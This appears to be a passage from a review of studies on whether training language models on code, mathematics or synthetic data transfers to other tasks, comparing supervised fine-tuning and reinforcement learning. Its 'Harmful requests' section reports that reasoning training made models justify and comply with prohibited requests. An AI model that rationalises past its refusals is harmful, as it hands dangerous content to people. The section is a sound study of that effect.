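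The programming language made little difference overall, though Python was often best for tests in ordinary language, and languages such as Java and Rust were often best for mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest that Python resembles English more closely, while the other languages spell out more structural detail.

### Training on patterns without human content

If arrangement is what matters, a model might benefit from data with no meaning. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* by adding a short stage of training on cellular automaton data before ordinary pretraining. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to a rule. Their grid was 12 by 12, and each cell had one of ten states. The rule was a small neural network with random settings, which determined each cell's next state from its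 current state and those of its eight neighbours.

The model learned to predict the next token in a series of these grids, with each token standing for a block of four cells. Every series followed a new rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the preceding grids and apply it, rather than rely on patterns memorised from earlier series. After 164 million tokens of this training, the model went on to normal pretraining on text, mathematics or code.

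Models trained on the automata first were better at predicting all three. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, the automata lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.66 to 13.82 on web pages and from 8.11 to 7.70 on mathematics. Starting with an equal amount of ordinary text gave no such benefit on either, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain.

The effect on reasoning was much smaller. Lee and colleagues took the models trained on mathematics, fine-tuned them on the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and gave them up to 32 attempts at each test question. The automata raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the share answered correctly on a single attempt from 3.8% to 4.4%. Both gains are statistically significant, but the models still failed more than 95% of the questions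 on a single attempt, so they aren't good at reasoning.

Models that began with much simpler data, strings of correctly nested brackets, did almost as well. They reached 37.4% with 32 attempts, which wasn't significantly different from the result with automata. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, beginning with automata gave no significant gain over ordinary pretraining.

The largest improvement was on BigBench-Lite, a varied set of tasks that includes logic puzzles. Scores rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts, but fell slightly with one attempt, from 15.4% to 15.0%. Training on the automata may have made the models' answers more varied without making a typical answer better. More variety helps when only one of several attempts has to be right.

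Lee and colleagues also tested which part of the model carried the benefit. After the automata stage, they reset different parts to random values and continued pretraining. Resetting the attention layers, which let a model use information from earlier in a sequence, did the most damage. The automata stage had also produced many more "induction heads", parts of these layers that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and help the model continue it in the same way. This could plausibly explain transfer between grids and language, since in both a model predicts better if it can find the relevant earlier material and apply it again.

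### Programs that write the training data

Lee and colleagues chose one kind of pattern in advance and drew its rules at random. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, search for patterns that would work better. In each of ten rounds, Claude wrote or revised a program that generates strings of abstract symbols. The strings followed rules such as nesting brackets, reversing a list or keeping track of a counter, and a filter rejected English words. The researchers trained a very small model on the strings, fine-tuned a copy on the task of interest, and kept the new version of the program only if the copy did at least as well as the best so far.

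One of the tasks was Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. With 9 to 12 blocks, as here, a plan takes about 30 actions, and a single illegal move invalidates it. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 10,000 solved puzzles and tested it on 200 new ones. To compare the generating programs fairly, they trained a fresh model on the data from each, using the same amount of training.

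Models trained on the optimised programs solved 21.6% of the puzzles on average, compared with 1.9% for models trained on a program that the researchers wrote from ideas in earlier studies. Models without any of this early training solved none. The models trained on the optimised programs also did better than those trained on the researchers' program on three other puzzles: sliding tiles into order (24.6% compared with 17.2%), pushing boxes onto targets (8.6% and 1.9%), and combining four numbers to reach a total (16.1% and 13.6%).

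Individual Blocksworld runs varied widely around the average. Across all the methods, some runs solved none of the puzzles, and the rest solved between 1.5% and 63.5%. Six of the nine runs with optimised programs reached the level of accuracy at which models began to solve puzzles, compared with two of the nine with the researchers' program. A plan of 30 actions fails if any one is wrong, so a small improvement in predicting each action can produce a sudden jump in the number of puzzles solved.

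The best evidence about which parts of code data help comes from a search in which Claude saw only its own programs and their scores, not the Blocksworld puzzles. None of the 298 rules it added concerned planning, yet the resulting models solved 19.6% of the puzzles, about the same as before. The scores still came from Blocksworld, so the search could favour patterns that suited the puzzles, but those patterns didn't imitate them.

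Programs optimised for one kind of task also helped with others. Those developed for Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle prepared models for English text and Python code about as well as programs developed for that purpose. Programs developed for encyclopedia articles led to a Blocksworld score of 15.8%, higher than the researchers' own program achieved, but results varied so much between runs that the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.10).

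These models had only 0.69 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Lee and colleagues' models. When Gu and colleagues tested three model sizes on encyclopedia articles, the advantage over the hand-written program shrank as the models grew, though none of these differences was significant. On text and code, the advantage also shrank with longer fine-tuning, so most of the benefit was faster learning.

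### Code, explanation or structure

Runnable code is clearly not essential, since pseudocode, flowcharts and even meaningless symbols can replace it. It is harder to judge whether explained steps help, because none of these studies compared good worked solutions with solutions of equal length and difficulty that left out the steps. The case for explained steps therefore depends mainly on the mathematics data selected by Zhao and colleagues, which also differed in other ways.

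Structure fits the results best, but the word has several meanings here. The mathematics that Zhao and colleagues selected was indented and divided into parts. Flowcharts show which step follows which. The automata have neither of these features, only a hidden rule that connects each grid to the next. In all three cases, a model can predict what comes next by keeping track of earlier material and applying a consistent rule to it. Code is unusually predictable in this way, which would explain why training on it sometimes helps with other tasks but isn't necessary for them.

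A developer therefore probably couldn't prevent this kind of transfer by leaving code out of pretraining, because mathematics and artificial data can also produce it. But the transfer was modest. The automata raised GSM8K scores by little more than one percentage point, and the models that learned to plan in Blocksworld needed to practise on 10,000 solved examples of that puzzle first.

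## One model trained only on mathematics, by two methods

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's pretraining data. Developers also train models on mathematics after pretraining, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the effects of the two methods may carry over to other tasks differently. To study this, Huan and colleagues first compared more than 20 finished models that anyone can download, then trained a single base model on the same mathematics problems with each method.

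### Comparing the finished models

The researchers used 12 tests, in three groups:

- The mathematics tests were MATH500, OlympiadBench and two years of the AIME, an American competition.
- The "other reasoning" tests were LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA (graduate-level science), HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists) and the planning problems of ACPBench.
- The "non-reasoning" tests were IFEval (following precise instructions), HaluEval (spotting invented facts), CoQA (questions about a passage) and MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long things last).

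To summarise the results they defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before

The index then compares the average gain in one of the other groups with the average gain in mathematics:

index = average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics × 100

The index is 100 if a model's other scores rose by the same percentage as its mathematics scores, and negative if its mathematics scores rose but the others fell.

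All nine SFT models in the published list had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval. The pattern is much less clear for other reasoning tasks. Two of the six reinforcement learning models scored below most of the SFT models, although Huan and colleagues write that the reinforcement learning models consistently had the higher index.

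The models also started from different versions. All six reinforcement learning models began as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned versions, whose scores had further to fall. On HaluEval, for example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6 before any mathematics training, and the base version scored 17.2. The comparison therefore can't show that SFT caused the losses.

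### The same problems, taught two ways

In the second step, Huan and colleagues removed this difference by using both methods to train the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The larger model can write a long passage of "thinking" before its answer or skip it, so they trained one SFT model on each kind of solution. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem.

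Both methods went through the problems about one and a half times, but that doesn't mean the amount of training was equal. If the stated batch size of 512 counts problems, the reinforcement learning model learned from about 1.1 million of its own attempts, while each SFT model learned from about 70,000 solutions.

| Test | Base model | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | Reinforcement learning |
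| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
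| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised all 12 scores. The model gained 11 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although this stage of its training included no programming problems. SFT with thinking did almost as well on most of the mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA, but it made the model worse at programming and apparently much worse at following instructions.

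Huan and colleagues also ran the comparison with 232,000 questions on subjects including mathematics, chemistry and business. The SFT model scored higher on AIME 2024 (35.0 against 24.4), but the reinforcement learning model scored higher on LiveCodeBench (32.9 against 19.7) and IFEval (72.0 against 31.7).

### One planning test and the index

For the reinforcement learning model, the relative gains in mathematics were 328% and 309% on the two AIME tests, 45% on MATH500 and 21% on OlympiadBench, an average of 176%. The gains in other reasoning were 35% on GPQA, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 7% on HeadQA and 511% on ACPBench, an average of 148%. Dividing 148 by 176 gives an index of about 84, but Huan and colleagues report 79.6. They also report an average score of 60.0 for other reasoning, although the model's four scores average 51.0. The 60.0 is probably a misprint, because the 5.1-point lead over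 SFT that they report fits 51.0 much better.

Almost all of the index comes from ACPBench. Without it, the average gain on other reasoning falls to 26% and the index to 15. The same calculation for SFT with thinking gives about 86 with ACPBench, slightly more than for reinforcement learning, and just below zero without it. (The published figure for that model, 68.6, is identical to its ACPBench score and may be a copying error.)

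The base models' scores are further evidence that the gain on ACPBench is mostly a format effect. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25% with four options per question and 10% with ten. Qwen3-14B-Base's score of 10.7 is therefore suspiciously low unless the questions have unusually many options. Other base models did even worse, including Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.3, far below random guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an older model half the size of Qwen3-14B-Base, scored 26.8, but it is unlikely to have been more than twice as good at planning.

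Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 64.3 on ACPBench with its thinking switched off, close to the 65 to 69 scored by the three mathematics-trained models. Any training that teaches Qwen3-14B to answer in the expected form may be enough to bring its score into the sixties.

The index is still unreliable without ACPBench, because low starting scores distort the mathematics side as well. The gains on the two AIME tests are over 300% mainly because the base model scored so low on them. Leaving them out too raises the index for reinforcement learning from 15 to 79. SFT without thinking got worse at programming but has the highest published index of the three models, 741.5, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for this model.

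Plain percentage points are a steadier measure. Reinforcement learning added about 26 points to the average mathematics score and 9.5 to the average of GPQA, LiveCodeBench and HeadQA. SFT with thinking added 22 points in mathematics and 1 to the average of those three tests. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore did transfer, mostly to science and programming, but they were smaller there than in mathematics.

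### Forgetting and thinking aloud

The SFT models' drops in score need the same scrutiny. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score around 50%. Poor judgment alone can't explain a score of 2.3%, so most of the answers must have failed in some other way.

In one published example, Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The SFT model instead began by thinking about the task, then went over the instructions repeatedly for more than 3,000 tokens. A checker that tests for the repeated request would mark this as a failure, even if the model could write a good resignation email.

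The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B can answer with thinking on or off. Switching it on lowered the model's score from 90.5 to 42.9 on IFEval, from 70.7 to 5.5 on HaluEval and from 44.1 to 2.6 on CoQA, even though the model's knowledge was the same in both tests. These low scores are close to those of the SFT model with thinking (42.3, 2.3 and 1.7). Much of the apparent forgetting therefore probably comes from thinking aloud when the test expects a short answer.

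That doesn't explain all the results. In thinking mode, the SFT model scored 38.2 on MC-TACO and the instruction-tuned model scored 66.1. Thinking also raised the instruction-tuned model's LiveCodeBench score from 51.8 to 81.0, so it can't by itself explain why SFT lowered the score on that benchmark.

### How far each method moves the model

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method disturbs what the model had already learned. They recorded each model's internal activity while it read the test questions, reduced the activity at each layer to two numbers using principal component analysis, and measured how far the average had moved from the base model's. On mathematics questions, the distance was 8.5 after reinforcement learning, 19.2 after SFT with thinking and 21.4 after SFT without it.

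The study also compared the models' next-token predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge. On IFEval, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the reinforcement learning model and 0.283 for the model trained by SFT without thinking. In a word puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, the reinforcement learning model wrote only 15 tokens whose rank among the likely next tokens differed from their rank in the base model, including "Now" and "define". The model trained by SFT with thinking wrote 390 such tokens, many of them words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Part of that difference is due to the length of its response, since it kept checking the answer after finding it.

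The training procedures make such a difference likely. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it generated, to which it already assigned fairly high probability. In SFT, it learns to imitate another model's wording, including habits that have nothing to do with solving the problem. Huan and colleagues switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that penalty can't explain the difference.

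It is less certain whether the smaller change causes the better transfer. On non-reasoning tasks, the model's internal activity changed almost as much after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after SFT with thinking (38.2), yet the average score was 53.2 after reinforcement learning and 21.1 after SFT. So the measure of internal change doesn't predict the scores very well.

Huan and colleagues changed their explanation in the version of the study published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They now credit "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and report that it helps transfer with either reinforcement learning or supervised learning. If they are right, a developer could get the same benefit by fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions. Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about reinforcement learning in their controlled experiment.

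### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that SFT can also transfer widely, and that some earlier studies stopped training too soon to see this. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at programming and science, and its IFEval score had fallen from 64.2 to 54.3.

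They then trained for eight passes. Scores on most tests fell early and then recovered, as these averages over three runs show:

| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 (one pass) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

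In the main run, LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1 and GPQA from 44.1 to 63.3. (Ren and colleagues give the base model's GPQA score as 44.1 in one place and 41.8 in others, which makes little difference to a gain of this size.)

Answer length helps explain the dip. The base model used about 1,100 tokens per problem on MATH500. After 20 updates it used 22,700, and by the end 5,300. The model seems to have learned to write longer answers before it learned to make the extra text useful. In one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but kept going until it reached the length limit. After 640 updates, it worked through the same problem by two methods, got different results, and found its mistake.

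Repeating problems also helped. With the number and size of updates held equal, eight passes through 2,500 problems produced a GPQA score of 59.9, compared with 46.8 for one pass through 20,000. Huan and colleagues' SFT models saw each problem only once or twice, so they may have missed some of this benefit.

But stopping early can't fully explain the earlier result. Huan and colleagues' training lasted about 138 updates, each on twice as many solutions as Ren and colleagues used. At 80 and 160 updates, Ren and colleagues' model was already better at programming than the base model, while Huan and colleagues' was worse. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in testing. The two teams reported LiveCodeBench scores of 29.7 and 37.5 for the same base model. Ren and colleagues also removed the model's thinking before grading IFEval, and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Their model's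 LiveCodeBench answers averaged about 19,000 tokens after one pass, so a lower limit would have cut many of them off.

These results also count against a strict version of the on-policy explanation. The solutions Ren and colleagues used came from another model, and training on them still improved programming and science, so transfer doesn't require a model to learn from its own answers. Doing so may still make transfer easier or limit the damage during training.

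Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same problems and for the same number of updates as SFT, and SFT did better on all five of their reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and GRPO's results depend heavily on how the reward is set up.

### What the solutions teach

To find out which part of the solutions mattered, Ren and colleagues removed the thinking and kept only the final step-by-step summary. The shortened dataset is a useful check for format effects because it kept the same problems, answers and required format, so it would teach a base model to finish its answers properly just as well. Training on it raised Qwen3-14B-Base to 40.3 on LiveCodeBench and 48.3 on GPQA, compared with 55.1 and 63.3 for the full solutions. Most of the gain on those two tests therefore came from the thinking.

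When the researchers replaced the answers with short human-written ones of mixed quality, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4, and even the MATH500 score fell, from 77.8 to 74.8. Researchers who used such data might wrongly conclude that SFT on mathematics never transfers.

The subject of the problems mattered less than one might expect. Ren and colleagues trained another copy of the model on Countdown, a game in which a player combines a few numbers to reach a target. To make 30 from 4, 6 and 9, for example, a player might try 4 × 6 + 9, get 33, go back, and find (9 − 4) × 6. The solutions contain a lot of this trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge.

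| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with thinking | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, without thinking | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown, with thinking | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Code, with thinking | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

Thinking about a number game improved the model's competition mathematics much more than reading tidy solutions to real mathematics problems did. Code was more effective still. A copy trained only on programming solutions scored 60.3 on the AIME, nearly as much as the copy trained on mathematics, and did equally well on GPQA. (A different model wrote the programming solutions, so the subject isn't the only thing that differs in that row.)

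Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general procedures, such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end. Alternatively, the model may have already known these procedures from pretraining, and the solutions elicited them. Even 20,000 rounds of Countdown can't have taught it the mathematics it needed for the AIME, so it must have already known at least that mathematics.

The results from weaker models fit this. With Countdown, Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 12.0 to 26.0 on the AIME but by less than 2 points on GPQA. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than either Qwen model but started with lower scores, barely improved at mathematics, though it gained 4 or 5 points on programming and science. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the mathematics solutions, and some of its scores fell. Its answers became long and stayed long, apparently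 because it had copied the length of the solutions but not the reasoning.

Format effects are a greater concern in the other model families. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but Gemma3-27B scored 8.2 before training and 50.3 afterwards. Part of that gain must come from giving readable answers. Instruction following also did not always recover. Granite-4.1-8B's programming score rose from 7.8 to 43.8, but its IFEval score was still down from 55.2 to 42.3 after all eight passes.

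### Five ways to train on mathematics

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison, also found that training on long solutions transfers better than training on short ones. It tested five approaches: further pretraining on mathematical text, SFT on questions from science and engineering as well as mathematics, SFT on short mathematics solutions, SFT on long ones, and reinforcement learning. Each model was compared with a version without the mathematics training. The approaches used different starting models, so their results can't be ranked precisely against one another.

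Further pretraining had mixed effects. DeepSeekMath did better than the coding model it was built from on six of eight general reasoning tests. Rho-Math improved on four and got worse on four. The model trained on science and engineering questions also improved on four, and got worse on three.

Training on short solutions gave the worst results. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Mistral 7B on ordinary conversations, each with a different set of short mathematics solutions added, and compared them with a copy fine-tuned on conversations alone. They report that one model declined on seven of the general tests and the other on eight, but their published scores show six declines for each. Most declines were small, at 1 to 3 points. Both models improved on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but still scored below 8%.

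Training on long solutions produced larger gains from far less data. The LIMO model was made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 817 mathematics examples. Its score rose from 26.4 to 44.5 on ZebraLogic, from 65.4 to 73.1 on LogiQA, a test of logical reading, and from 69.3 to 77.5 on the CruxEval programming test. Its answers also grew longer, from about 410 tokens to 2,300 on LogiQA. So few examples probably taught the model little that was new. More likely, they elicited an existing ability to reason through these problems at length, which the model now did by default.

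The cleanest comparison used a second model, s1.1, which was trained on 1,000 long solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions to about 420 tokens on average, then trained another copy of the starting model on the same questions with the shortened solutions. s1.1 scored 37.0 on ZebraLogic and 73.9 on LogiQA. The model trained on shortened solutions scored 21.1 and 59.6, both lower than the starting model's scores. GPT-4o may have made the solutions worse as well as shorter, but the result agrees with what Ren and colleagues found when they removed the thinking.

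Reinforcement learning raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on LogiQA from 54.8 to 63.9 and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 79.8 to 91.4, but left its GPQA score at 53.0. The 7-billion-parameter version's GPQA score rose from 39.4 to 51.0, while its scores on the other general tests hardly changed.

Results like that GPQA gain depend heavily on how the models are tested. Huan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the same SimpleRL project and found that its GPQA score fell from 37.5 to 29.3. Both teams also tested LIMO against the model it started from. Zhou and colleagues found a GPQA improvement of 5 points, while Huan and colleagues found one of 22. Differences of a few points between training methods therefore mean very little when different teams measured them.

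Zhou and colleagues also trained on code, fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 110,000 examples of programming instructions that did not include long thinking. The model improved clearly on ZebraLogic but not across the other reasoning tests. Ren and colleagues' code-trained model improved much more widely, but it was a stronger model and its training examples included long thinking.

### Harmful requests

Training on long solutions also made models comply with harmful requests more often. Ren and colleagues tested three models before and after mathematics training, using 300 requests from HEx-PHI, which covers ten kinds of prohibited content. GPT-4.1 graded each response from 1 to 5, and a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded substantially more often on all three models after training on solutions with thinking. Training on the same solutions without the thinking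 raised the success rate much less.

Before training, the models often refused in a sentence or two. After training, they typically began with a warning, gave a justification for helping, such as that the answer was "for educational purposes", and then provided the harmful details among caveats. Ren and colleagues searched Qwen3-14B's responses for phrases that justified helping, and found them in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without thinking and 67.3% after training with thinking. Across the stages of training with thinking, the frequency of these justifications had a correlation of 0.979 with the rate of successful attacks.

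These percentages may partly reflect the length of the responses, because the search flagged any response with more than two of the listed phrases, and a longer response has more room for them. The models were also base models, without the safety training that companies normally add before release, and the experiment doesn't show whether such training would undo the damage.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the harm is a kind of transfer. A model trained on mathematics solutions full of false starts learns to keep looking for a way around an obstacle, and when a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's tendency to refuse.

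## Reinforcement learning on one domain at a time

When Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, all 12 of its test scores rose. But Hu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) concluded that such gains "can vanish on domains with different reasoning patterns". They based this on an audit of 18 finished models and their experiment with three copies of one small model.

### An audit of 18 models

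Hu and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for reasoning models whose makers had used reinforcement learning and disclosed the data. They gave each model and its starting version the same 16 benchmarks, then averaged the changes in score separately for in-domain and out-of-domain tests:

average change = sum of (number of answers × change in score) ÷ total number of answers

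A benchmark with many questions therefore counts for more than a short one.

On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in other domains. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 in a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. That loss is close to zero, so the audit suggests that this training made little difference in those areas on average.

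Results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domain they were trained on, while two gained 25 points or more. Without those two, the average in-domain change would be −0.2 points instead of +2.87.

The large gains of these two models look like format effects. One started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The 3-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 67.3%. The larger version is unlikely to be so much worse at Python, so most of its answers probably failed for some other reason. The other model's starting version scored 4.3% on TabFact, which asks whether a statement about a table is true, so guessing would score about 50%.

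Format effects can also produce losses. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where a model that could not read tables would get about half of the questions right by guessing. This model's out-of-domain loss of 26 points accounts for about 1.5 points of the 3.19-point average loss.

(One suspiciously low score is probably a misprint. Hu and colleagues write that a finance model fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, but their full table gives 32.6% and 12.8%.)

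The medians, which are less affected by a few extreme models, are +1.7 points in-domain and −2.5 points out-of-domain. The direction of the result is the same, but the gap is smaller.

### Three copies of one small model

In their controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems each from mathematics, code or other subjects. These are most of the results, in percent:

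| Test | Before | Mathematics | Code | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
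| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

None of the three copies made a statistically significant gain outside the domain it was trained on. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points elsewhere, and both changes were significant. But the second figure combines programming, where this copy mostly improved, with the other subjects, where it got worse. Training on code was less useful. It more than doubled the score on one programming test, BigCodeBench, but lowered the score on another, HumanEval, by 12 points, and it didn't improve mathematics overall.

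The losses in medicine, law, finance and fact-checking come mainly from FinBench. The mathematics copy lost 7.3 points on that test, while its scores on the other four changed by between −2.8 and +2.0 points. The copy trained on other subjects lost more on FinBench (10.6 points), although Hu and colleagues count finance as in-domain for it. Its training questions came from a collection covering many subjects, so finance is only loosely in-domain.

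Hu and colleagues think that transfer between domains depends on how similar their reasoning is. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test questions and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, calculating or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the other subjects, and 0.69 between code and the other subjects.

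These figures only partly explain the results. Jeffreys divergence is the same in both directions, but mathematics helped with programming much more than programming helped with mathematics. By this measure, mathematics is also not much farther from the other subjects than from code.

### How far the verdict holds

The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so this experiment measures only how much reinforcement learning adds after that, and only in a very small model.

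Chance is another concern because each result comes from a single training run. The significance test accounts for random variation in which questions a benchmark contains, but not in training. The published results include two versions of the mathematics copy after one pass through the data. One scored 87.1% on MATH-500 and 23.3% on MedQA, while the other scored 72.6% and 30.8%. Repeating the training or changing the test settings can apparently change a score by more than the effects being studied.

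Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model, on the mathematics problems. It gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points out-of-domain, and the second gain was also statistically significant. They consider this consistent with their main result because the gap between the two gains was about 5 points, as it was for the Qwen model. But that gap shows only that mathematics improved more than the other domains, which could happen even if some of the improvement transferred.

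Much of the Llama model's out-of-domain gain is doubtful evidence of better reasoning. Its score on MedQA, a medical exam, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems don't teach medicine, so the knowledge behind most of those answers must already have been in the model. The training either elicited that knowledge or taught the model to present its answers in a form the scorer could parse. Meanwhile, its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

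Training the Qwen model for longer didn't help its performance outside mathematics. After 100 updates on mathematics, it had gained 1.74 points in-domain and lost 0.31 out-of-domain. After 1,200 updates, about two passes through the data, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47. In Ren and colleagues' experiment with supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, most scores outside mathematics fell early and then recovered.

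### Six subjects compared

Law and medicine differ from mathematics partly because they depend on knowing a lot of facts. A better test of whether reasoning transfers would use tasks that need little outside knowledge, such as logic puzzles. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, included such tasks in Guru, a collection of about 92,000 problems in six domains:

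- Mathematics, with 54,400 problems, many from competitions.
- Code, with 18,100 programming problems.
- Science, with 3,600 questions taken from the web.
- Logic, with 6,300 puzzles. In zebra puzzles, for example, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house.
- Simulation, with 3,700 problems about what a program will output or which input it must have received.
- Tables, with 6,100 questions about data in tables.

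For the transfer experiment, the researchers drew 3,000 problems from each domain. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on each set and another on all 18,000 problems, then repeated this with the 32-billion-parameter version. As in Huan and colleagues' experiment, these were base models, and the researchers trained them using GRPO with 16 attempts at each problem.

Training on mathematics, code or science improved performance on the other two, mainly on easier tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval. Gains on harder tests, such as AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, were much smaller. Performance on logic, simulation and table problems improved little unless the model trained on the same kind of problem, although the larger model also improved modestly on tables after training on other domains. Cheng and colleagues present these results as a grid of colours scaled separately for each test,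 so a warm colour can represent a small gain.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison with other groups' models gives a better idea of the size of the effects. Guru-7B was trained on the whole collection. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, which they describe as focused on mathematics, started from the same base model as Guru-7B.

| Test | Guru-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | SimpleRL 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
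| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 16.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| SuperGPQA (science) | 31.8 | 29.8 | 27.3 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| ARC-AGI (logic) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| CruxEval, finding the input (simulation) | 61.7 | 69.4 | 56.3 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| FinQA (tables) | 34.7 | 37.6 | 35.1 |

The mathematics models failed almost completely on zebra puzzles. But Open-Reasoner-Zero beat Guru-7B on FinQA and on one of the simulation tests, even though Guru-7B had been trained on both kinds of task.

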